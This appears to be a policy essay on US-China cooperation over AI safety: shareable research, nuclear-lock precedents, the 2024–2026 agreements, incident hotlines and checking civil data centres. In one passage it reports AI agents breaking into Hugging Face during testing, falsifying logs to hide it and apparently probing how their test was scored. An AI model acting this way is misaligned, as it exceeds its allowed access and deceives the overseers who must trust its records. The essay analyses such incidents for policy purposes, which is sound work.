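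Other dangers are military from the start. Autonomous weapons, attacks on a rival's computer networks and advice to commanders in a nuclear crisis could do great harm, and civil agreements do not cover them. An accident on a classified network might stay hidden even if the model came from a civil company. Claude Gov records risk scores for the prompts it receives, but the court found that Anthropic can't see those scores. A civil incident channel would receive information about such an accident only if the government volunteered it.

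Nuclear safeguards left the superpowers' arsenals alone because inspectors examined civil plants and the bombs were elsewhere. A civil rule on AI would be harder to confine to civil uses. If it changed how developers train and test their general models, it would make some military systems safer too, and so cover more of the danger than Atoms for Peace did. But a government that fears losing a military advantage has reason to resist such a rule, even if the text never mentions its army. Governments will more readily accept rules that cover only how civilians use a finished model, but those rules would leave the military versions unchanged.

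## Which AI safety research could rivals share without strengthening each other's militaries?

Safety research could improve military models as well as civil ones, because a method that makes one model more reliable will often work on another. Governments are wary of sharing such methods, since a more reliable model may also make a better weapon.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, tried to sort technical safety research by how risky it would be to share. They use "cooperation" to cover both coordination, in which governments agree on a goal, such as a testing standard, and pursue it separately, and collaboration, in which they do the work together.

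### What could go wrong

Joint research might advance dangerous capabilities for everyone, which would be a loss both for a government that wanted those capabilities to itself and for one that wanted nobody to have them. It might instead help the rival in particular, for instance by giving a lagging country access to knowledge, computing power or skilled people.

Cooperation can also expose secrets about things other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's networks, researchers need to know where those networks are weak, and few governments would show that to a rival. Finally, a partner might use the project for sabotage, perhaps by building a backdoor (a hidden means of access) into software that both sides then install.

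Bucknall and colleagues considered these four risks in four areas of research. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system or the computers it runs on. Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard for reporting incidents. Infrastructure is the shared computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

| Area | Advances everyone's AI | Advances the rival's AI | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
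|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most methods | Unlikely if both sides already know what they are checking | Possible, about chips and data-centre security | Possible, through backdoors that fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal where knowledge is already common | Little, if the parties avoid sensitive topics | Little, though states may bend standards to their advantage |
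| Infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Considerable, through backdoors or misuse of computing power |
| Evaluations | Unlikely, except indirectly | Serious for some testing techniques | Serious for weapons and cyber tests, small for others | Small for shared test questions, larger for joint tests |

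They judged verification and protocols the easier areas for rivals, but did not rule out the other two.

### Why checking and rule-writing come out best

Verification research is relatively safe for rivals to share because it checks claims that one side has already made. For example, a verifier checks whether a developer used a particular dataset, whereas an evaluator might try to discover what data the model learned from. Similarly, a method for confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model gives a rival little help in training a better one.

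Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft could carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the others would see. Similar limits might work for AI if the two sides first agreed exactly which facts the checks would reveal.

Protocols are relatively safe to share because the parties mostly write down what they already know. A standard for protecting model weights can specify what the protection must achieve without describing any company's own defences. A common definition of an "AI incident" would let governments compare their records. Governments and companies sometimes steer international standards to suit themselves, but this is more likely to lead to lost sales than lost military secrets.

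Bucknall and colleagues based this ranking on expert judgement about how each kind of research works, and did not measure what had leaked from past projects. They also didn't assess benefits, so a low-risk area isn't necessarily valuable. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and Chinese officials might disagree about what is sensitive.

The case for protocols is stronger than the case for verification. Inspectors who visit a data centre to confirm one fact could also learn about its chips and security, a trade-off that Vaynman and Volpe found in arms control. Some mathematical methods of proving that a system meets its specification could also reveal properties that its developers didn't know about. Verification is low-risk only when the parties choose a narrow claim and a way of checking it that reveals little else.

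### A safety method that improved the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how safety research can raise capability. A model produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict what people will like, then adjust the first model until its answers score well. The same method can train a model to politely refuse to help with a crime or to answer an accounting question clearly.

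Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models much more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained partly with RLHF to those from its ordinary 175-billion-parameter model. A large part of making a model safe is getting it to do what it is told, which customers and armies also want. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that RLHF can also train a model to follow any set of values, including Chinese Communist Party ideology.

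Withholding RLHF now would achieve nothing, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017 and developers in both countries use it. But its history shows how hard it would be to screen safety research for military value before sharing it. A panel screening the 2017 paper would have seen simulated robots learning to do backflips, and would have had to guess that the technique would later help turn language models into popular products.

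Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, raises a similar difficulty. Researchers hope to use it to show that a system is safe enough for its purpose. But according to RAND, its discoveries have also inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases. More efficient designs would particularly help Chinese developers, because the United States restricts their access to advanced chips.

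### Tests that reveal what a state knows

Tests for biological or cyber capability measure a model without improving it, but sharing them is still risky because writing a good one takes knowledge that governments keep secret. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, experts have to ask about the steps where people usually fail. Their questions would show a rival which steps they consider hardest, and the marking scheme might explain how to complete them.

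A test can also become a training tool. If a developer can automatically score how well a model breaks into computers, it can train the model to raise that score. Evaluators also use techniques to draw out a model's best performance, so that they don't underestimate the danger. One early technique was to tell the model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its results on many tasks. Sharing an equally effective new technique would improve a rival's models.

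Many tests don't have these problems. Rivals could measure together whether models give false or biased answers, and would benefit from each other's knowledge of languages and cultures. They could also share the software that runs a test while keeping their own questions private. The British government's safety institute built one such program, Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation built another, Moonshot. An international network of safety institutes used both in a trial of joint testing.

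### What American and Chinese researchers already share

American and Chinese academics have worked together on AI safety for years. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner on American AI safety papers, and it still held that place in 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues had complete data. Most of the American papers, however, had no foreign co-author.

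These figures show that political rivalry did not stop joint research, but not whether that research was harmless. Academics choose partners for their own reasons and follow general rules, such as checking a partner's name against sanctions lists. Nobody has traced what happened to the results afterwards. A case from outside safety research also gives reason for caution. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in China introduced deep residual networks, a new way of building neural networks that greatly advanced the whole field.

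In April 2025 more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who took part as individuals. Their report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), identifies "areas of mutual interest", meaning work that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. Its examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk, some methods of verification, and standards for managing risk. It compares these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange as competitors.

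The aircraft comparison suits rival companies better than rival armies. A crash can make passengers nervous about flying in any plane, which hurts both manufacturers. But a general might welcome a failure in the other side's military AI if the damage stayed there. The argument for sharing safety research is strongest for preventing accidents that could spread and misuse by third parties both governments fear, such as terrorists.

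The agreement in Singapore is also not independent support for the ranking by Bucknall and colleagues, because *The Singapore Consensus* cites their work for the idea of mutual interest and several people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contributed to both.

The group met again in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and then published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Contributors to this update included employees of Alibaba, Huawei, Anthropic and Microsoft. The update added a fourth field of research to the earlier three, on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse that nobody prevented. Some of this work hardly involves AI models. For instance, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences. This protects every country from a terrorist with a capable model, without giving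 any army a better model.

According to the update, sharing much of this research would serve every party "at little to no competitive cost". That is plausible for DNA screening or a common form for incident reports, but much less so for some of the update's own priorities, which include harder tests of offensive cyber skills and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker. These tests have become more urgent because several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models will help someone make a biological weapon, but they are also among the hardest to share.

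*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that some joint testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks has begun, including simulated exercises and shared platforms, but that participation in joint assessments of the most serious risks remains limited. Rivals could get part of the benefit of joint testing by agreeing on a threshold, such as how much help to a novice is too much, and then testing their own models in private. Each would still have to decide whether to believe the other's results, which makes verification important.

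### Locks on a rival's bombs

The nuclear rivals once shared a safety measure for the weapons themselves, the permissive action link, which is a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. It guards against use by a thief, a rogue officer or an ally acting alone. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records the decision and the need for extra money from Congress.

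The United States then let the Soviet Union know about the locks. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, discussed them in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It is less clear how much else the United States shared. Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared "basic designs", and RAND refers to shared technology, but neither says it handed over a lock or drawings detailed enough to build one. Bucknall and colleagues also say that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons, so the Americans probably shared mainly the principle behind the locks.

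The Soviets may have needed only the principle behind the locks. Their engineers could design their own, and a government would be unlikely to trust a foreign lock on its bombs because the maker might have built in a way to jam it. Sharing only the idea therefore avoided most of the risk of sabotage as well as the risk to American secrets.

This precedent suggests drawing the line between safety and fighting power, rather than between civil and military uses as Atoms for Peace and the space station did. The United States helped an enemy make its weapons safer. A lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive or a missile more accurate, but it makes an unauthorised launch less likely, and the United States would have been the probable target. Cooperation of this kind can address the military danger that a civil agreement leaves out.

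Making a weapon safer can also make a rival's military stronger. American officials decided against giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons, partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep them closer to readiness. AI safety research could have a similar effect. Suppose a military AI system fails in 2 per cent of its missions and an army flies 100 missions a year with it, so that it fails twice a year. If shared research halves the failure rate and the army responds by flying 300 missions, the system will fail three times a year, and the army will also be stronger.

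The second lesson RAND draws from the locks is that sharing was easier between American and Soviet specialists because they had dealt with each other before, while a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories did work together from 1994 to 1999 on storing and monitoring bomb material, and the two governments later opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. In July 2026, NTI helped bring American and Chinese experts together at the centre to keep unofficial talks going.

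### Can anyone separate safety from capability?

RAND objects that much of AI safety research has no equivalent of the simple lock. Just as better "seatbelts and brakes" let a driver go faster, an army that can trust and control its AI will use it for more important jobs. On this view, safety is part of what makes a military system effective, so a country can't share safety research without also improving its rival's military systems.

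*Safetywashing* (2024) offers some evidence by comparing models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability. About half of the safety tests largely tracked general ability. More capable models did better on tests of truthfulness and of alignment, which means getting a model to do what people intend. Scores on other tests, such as those for bias, had little connection to general ability. More capable models did worse on tests for flattering users and for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, showing more of both.

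These correlations show that more capable models tend to score higher on certain safety tests. They don't show that safety research makes models more capable, which is the objection to sharing it with a rival. The models in the study are also now old. But the study does help to show where safety doesn't improve with capability. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model, for instance, makes it worse at something an attacker would want. A rival army would gain little from knowing how the method works, and could choose not to apply it to its own models. The list of what to remove would be more sensitive than the method.

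RAND prefers non-technical subjects, such as how to run a safety institute, where to set danger thresholds and how to report incidents. It thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. RAND's preference is close to what Bucknall and colleagues say about protocols. The two differ more over technical work such as verification, which Bucknall and colleagues favour and RAND would approach more cautiously.

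Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), is a rough guide to the cases in between. Suppose a safety method is worth 5 to any military that has it, and the United States finds it first. If it keeps the method, V is 5 and W is 0, so U = 5 + 5k. If it shares the method, both sides gain 5 and the gap disappears. Each side also gains some protection, s, because the other's systems are less likely to cause a disaster that spreads, so U = 5 + s. Sharing is better only if s is greater than 5k. If k is 1, the protection must be worth more than 5, and if k is 3, more than 15.

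Sharing a method gives away less military value if the rival would soon have found it anyway, because the sharer loses only a temporary lead. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques, but argues that even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. A shared form for reporting incidents has close to zero military value, so almost any safety benefit justifies sharing it, even with a bitter enemy. A method like RLHF would have needed a very large safety benefit to justify sharing it, and in 2017 nobody could have estimated that benefit or the method's military value.

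## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They had not agreed to share safety research or to test each other's models. They had also said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons and, according to one American official, that humans should be involved in other military decisions too. No treaty binds either country to any of this, and some of the agreements are on much firmer record than others:

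| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing specific; officials exchanged views | Each side's description of the talks |
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A published statement |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold talks between the two governments on AI | Announcements by both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | To set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Separate written statements that nearly match |
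| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | The US Treasury secretary's spoken account |

### From Geneva to Peru

Presidents Biden and Xi discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, California, in November 2023, and authorised talks between their officials, who met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported that both sides called the meeting "constructive". But four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

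The two delegations seem to have wanted different things. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a specialised forum for managing AI risk. China seemed to treat them as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate, which would make export controls an obvious subject for its delegation. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

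In August 2024 a Chinese press release pointed to a second round of talks (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, 2024), but the round did not take place before Biden left office. That November, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is much narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how some newspapers have described it. An army could use AI to analyse radar signals or plan communications and still leave the decision to fire to a person. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both sides can accept.

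The two presidents probably gave up little by making the promise, since neither likely wanted a machine to make that decision. Sullivan valued it mainly as a first sign that the two governments could agree on anything about AI.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but the team showed little interest. That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to break into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals and led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May.

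At the Beijing summit, the two leaders agreed only that their governments would hold talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this first, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed it on 19 May in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American media had reported that the summit agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors, but The Wire China notes that neither government had confirmed this. If the reports were right, the two sides planned from the start to discuss a military subject alongside two largely civil ones.

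In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) could report little about the new talks beyond the decision to hold them.

### Two statements from Washington

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who usually negotiate over trade, met in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Economic officials discussed an AI communication channel there, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026).

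After the visit the two governments published separate statements. The Chinese one, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh in a list of eight, between drug enforcement and the lease of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The news story *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American version:

| | White House | Chinese government |
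|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its subject | "Risks and benefits" | The same |
| The next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The incident channel | They agreed to establish one | The same |

These differences are small. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese list doesn't use it. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, so an official who later read the term literally could argue that an accident with an ordinary AI system fell outside the agreement.

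Neither statement defines an incident, names the agency that would report one, or specifies who would answer. They also don't limit the dialogue or the channel to civil AI, whereas the mandate of the UN's scientific panel on AI covers only non-military AI.

The closest thing to a civil–military split is in the layout of the Chinese list, which adds after its eight numbered items that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports the memorandum as separate work. The armed forces would therefore have their own line, but nothing in the AI item excludes AI incidents caused by an army.

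### What did they agree in Shenzhen?

The incident channel was still under development on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November, however, the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen two days later.

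The best-known result of the meeting comes from a CNBC interview on 20 November, in which Bessent said the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone's choice of target, but a general could satisfy the second by approving a whole campaign and leaving every target to the software. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, also raises the question of what the agreement covers, but found no answer from the American government.

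The understanding is not in any written statement from the talks, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", but doesn't mention weapons. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

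There is therefore good evidence that the presidents discussed human control, and much weaker evidence that Xi accepted a rule for his armed forces. Bessent was in a position to know, but he was also presenting the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip.

Even a sincere promise might change little without clearer limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. Under that pressure, he said, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then still be involved in every decision, but only to approve what the machine recommended.

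The civil side of the talks moved slowly too. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate regulation but gives no details of either. In September the two governments agreed to establish an incident channel, but by the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes only an agreement in principle to explore one. News coverage of Shenzhen describes a conversation between the presidents but mentions no separate session of the dialogue that both statements had promised for November.

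Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Before the summit, their governments were arguing over new Chinese regulations that Washington said put foreign companies at risk.

### What counts as an incident?

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* published two questions from Stephen Wu, an investor. He asked whether the agreement would define an incident as a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and "who sits at each end" of the line. Neither question was answered at the meeting.

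Analysts have suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, often online) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

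The choice of threshold would decide whether the best-known incidents of 2026 counted. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. They tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Triolo's threshold would cover the Hugging Face case, because the victim was in the United States, but not the Australian one. Chan's would probably cover neither. China was not the victim in either case, so the two governments have not yet had to handle the kind of incident the channel is mainly for.

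A government also has to find out about an incident before it can report it. Triolo said both countries would first need rules that make AI companies report serious incidents at home. China's AI regulations already required some incident reporting when RAND reviewed them in 2025. But companies don't always know what their own systems have done. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, so even under a perfect reporting law, it could not have told the American government that its agents were involved until a week after the attack ended.

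It is also unclear who would answer an AI hotline. Triolo suggested technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that a hotline endorsed by the presidents will be "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

### Why an incident channel cannot be purely civil

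Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, divides AI incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks that use AI. A civil channel would need to cover both, because a country that finds intruders in its networks doesn't know which it is facing and would call mainly to find out.

If the victim in July had been a Chinese power company, its engineers would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders, traced some of them to American servers, and found falsified logs. An American military cyber unit might have left much the same evidence. METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face case, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, which nobody at the power company could have guessed.

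Researchers in both countries worry about this. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way, though he thought a hotline would be a step in the right direction. Tsinghua CISS warns that rivals who distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

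A phone call may not help much without evidence. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that an intrusion was a deliberate American attack, and Washington then tells them it was an accident. Washington would certainly say so after a real accident, but it might also say so after eight out of ten attacks, so the chance that it was an attack falls only to about 26 per cent. If Washington also sends test records, which it could produce after nine out of ten accidents but could fake after only one out of ten attacks, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. But those records would also reveal how an American company tests its models and how its controls failed.

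Governments that excluded their military and intelligence operations from the channel to keep it civil would reveal those operations by doing so. For example, if American officials explained every civil accident but declined to discuss one intrusion, China could infer that the intrusion was military. To keep such an operation secret, the officials would have to lie through the channel, and once China caught them, it would have little reason to believe their next honest warning. Armed forces also use models from the same companies that supply civilians, so an agent on a military network could escape from a test just as a civil one did.

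The two governments could promise to report only accidents at civil companies and leave everything else to the planned military line. Each would then have less to disclose, but whoever received a warning would still have to tell the people who would decide whether to retaliate. Sisson told VOA that if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, both leaders should hear about it quickly.

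### How far can the talks go?

American officials say they can cooperate on safety and still compete for the lead. Bessent called these "two very different" matters and insisted the United States must stay ahead. He also claimed that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, although American companies' models had carried out the intrusions that made an incident channel seem urgent. Trump has said he wants "reasonable" regulation that doesn't destroy trillions of dollars of value, and he does not want to share America's technological lead.

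Some former officials support the talks for reasons that would not reassure Beijing. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the American embassy there, said dialogue lets the United States see where China is going with AI. Ending it, she said, would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. Chow reports this as an argument for American security, but Chinese officials in Geneva suspected the United States of a similar motive.

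Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, thinks Chinese leaders do care about the most advanced AI and have fallen behind for lack of computing power, whatever they say about having other priorities. The Los Angeles Times notes that China has used claims of being behind to win concessions in earlier negotiations, for example when it joined the World Trade Organization. Sullivan thinks Chinese officials really did find the extreme risks abstract. If he is right, Mythos may have changed their minds, but if Remler is right, they may have resumed talks because they were falling behind.

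Chinese analysts mostly recommend starting small. Tsinghua CISS considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising subject for early cooperation, beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Other Chinese scholars have proposed agreeing on terms for AI risks, or running the same exercise separately in each country. Neither requires handing over technology. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua, told The Straits Times that the summits should be judged by whether they produce working arrangements that don't need a president to step in for every dispute.

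Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could accommodate. He argued that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. If so, China has little reason to accept limits. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help each government understand the risks. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, but considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

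*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls out of the talks and exchanging technical best practices without negotiating over them. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting fits that approach. It discussed AI safety without mentioning chips, even though China had threatened countermeasures over them two days earlier. This was a change from Geneva, but it may not last. Beijing has good reason to keep Trump friendly while it tries to stop further chip restrictions, and will have less reason if it fails to stop them.

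Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when tension is high, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, also believe that regular, narrow talks can last. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

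## How could a civil AI agreement be designed and checked?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents. These promises need little checking because neither country has accepted a limit on what it builds or runs. A more ambitious civil agreement could take at least four forms:

| Design | What the parties share or limit | What they must verify | How it is likely to fail |
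|---|---|---|---|
| Civil institutions only | Research, standards and common terms | Little beyond whether the partner contributes | It leaves out the armed forces, and may avoid other important subjects too |
| Declared civil data centres | The use of computers on a declared list | That the chips are there, that they do only declared work, and that no large site is missing from the list | Military use of a finished model looks like civil use |
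| Named risks, whoever runs the system | Tests and safeguards against particular dangers | That each system passed the tests and has not changed since | Governments exempt their classified systems |
| Observable behaviour | Actions such as attacks on hospitals | Who was responsible | The response comes after the harm |

### Civil institutions only

The Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of a Canadian and French proposal and launched in June 2020, is an example of civil-only cooperation. Its terms of reference stated that it would "not work on issues of national defence". Its members shared reports and expertise, so it needed no inspections.

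Another part of the same clause caused more trouble by limiting the partnership to applying agreed principles and keeping it from developing "high-level AI norms or policy", a condition the first Trump administration had demanded. According to Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?*, the steering committee read the restriction so broadly for the first three years that the partnership's experts could not study AI governance at all. Bryson was one of those experts, so this is partly a participant's complaint. If their account is right, reluctant members can keep narrowing a civil body's remit until it loses much of its purpose, even when no military secret is at stake.

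The partnership is weak evidence about how military rivals would cooperate, since an American official called it "a good counter to China". A version that included both the United States and China could work on the subjects safest to share, such as incident forms. Its members would not have to trust each other much, but they couldn't ask what happened on a military network.

### Declared civil data centres

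A more demanding agreement would require each government to list its civil AI data centres, the chips in them and the work they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such a list into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that models and their outputs came from the declared process, and that the models meet the agreed rules. They must also account for all the computing done at known sites and make sure that no large site is hidden. This resembles nuclear material accounting, with computing power in place of uranium.

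Checking that the chips are present is fairly easy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes inspectors picking chip serial numbers at random and asking the operator to produce those chips. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips but has moved 5,000 elsewhere. Each chip picked has a 5 per cent chance of being missing, so a sample of 59 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 50 chips are missing, they need to check nearly 6,000 for the same chance.

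A chip can also stay in its rack and do forbidden work. How much this matters depends on how long the work takes. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, an assumed figure. Together, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19, so a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes:

5 × 10^26 ÷ 4 × 10^19 = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days

If the operator secretly diverts 5 per cent of the chips, the same run takes twenty times as long, or about eight years, and the model would be obsolete before it was finished. A secret run of this size at a declared site therefore poses little risk if inspectors can reliably detect a 5 per cent diversion.

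How an agreement could be designed and checked changes if it covers smaller training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which limit training. The strictest prohibits runs above 10^24 operations, while the loosest two allow runs of up to 10^27.

| Size of training run (operations) | Time on all 100,000 chips | Time on 5,000 diverted chips |
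|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7 hours | 6 days |
| 10^25 | 3 days | 58 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | 145 days | 8 years |
| 10^27 | 289 days | 16 years |

Monitoring that misses a 5 per cent diversion would still be able to enforce a limit of 10^27 operations, but it would be nearly useless for a limit of 10^24. The problem grows over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. To keep covering that capability, an agreement has to lower its limit, and inspectors then have to detect smaller diversions.

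### Civil chips doing military work

Using a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token therefore needs 4 × 10^11 operations per token. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model. If they ran at only a tenth of the earlier speed, the 5,000 diverted chips could still produce 500,000 tokens a second, enough to run 10,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each.

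An intelligence agency could use those copies day and night to read intercepted messages or search a rival's software for flaws. Even 50 chips could run 100 copies, enough for many military jobs. Accounting may therefore detect a secret training run but miss military use of a model that a company trained openly.

The armed forces may not need to divert any chips. They could copy the model's weights onto their own computers, and the civil data centre's records would still balance, because copying a file removes nothing. They could also rent time at a civil data centre like any other customer, and the operator's declaration that its chips were running a model for customers would still be true.

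Baker and colleagues doubt that power sensors could reliably reveal small deployments, which could fall within the sensors' margin of error. They think security features built into chips, or devices that read the data passing between chips, might do better by confirming that a model stays on approved hardware and that all its uses are known. But inspectors who could see every use of a model would also learn what a rival's officials and companies were asking it. The conflict between detecting uses and keeping them private is sharpest for military uses, which a civil agreement would need to rule out.

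Baker and colleagues also consider a rule against frontier models specialised for military purposes, which governments might enforce by restricting the use of weapons data in training. They point out that small systems, which the rule would not cover, may be good enough for narrow military jobs. The rule would also not cover an ordinary commercial model that an army uses without retraining.

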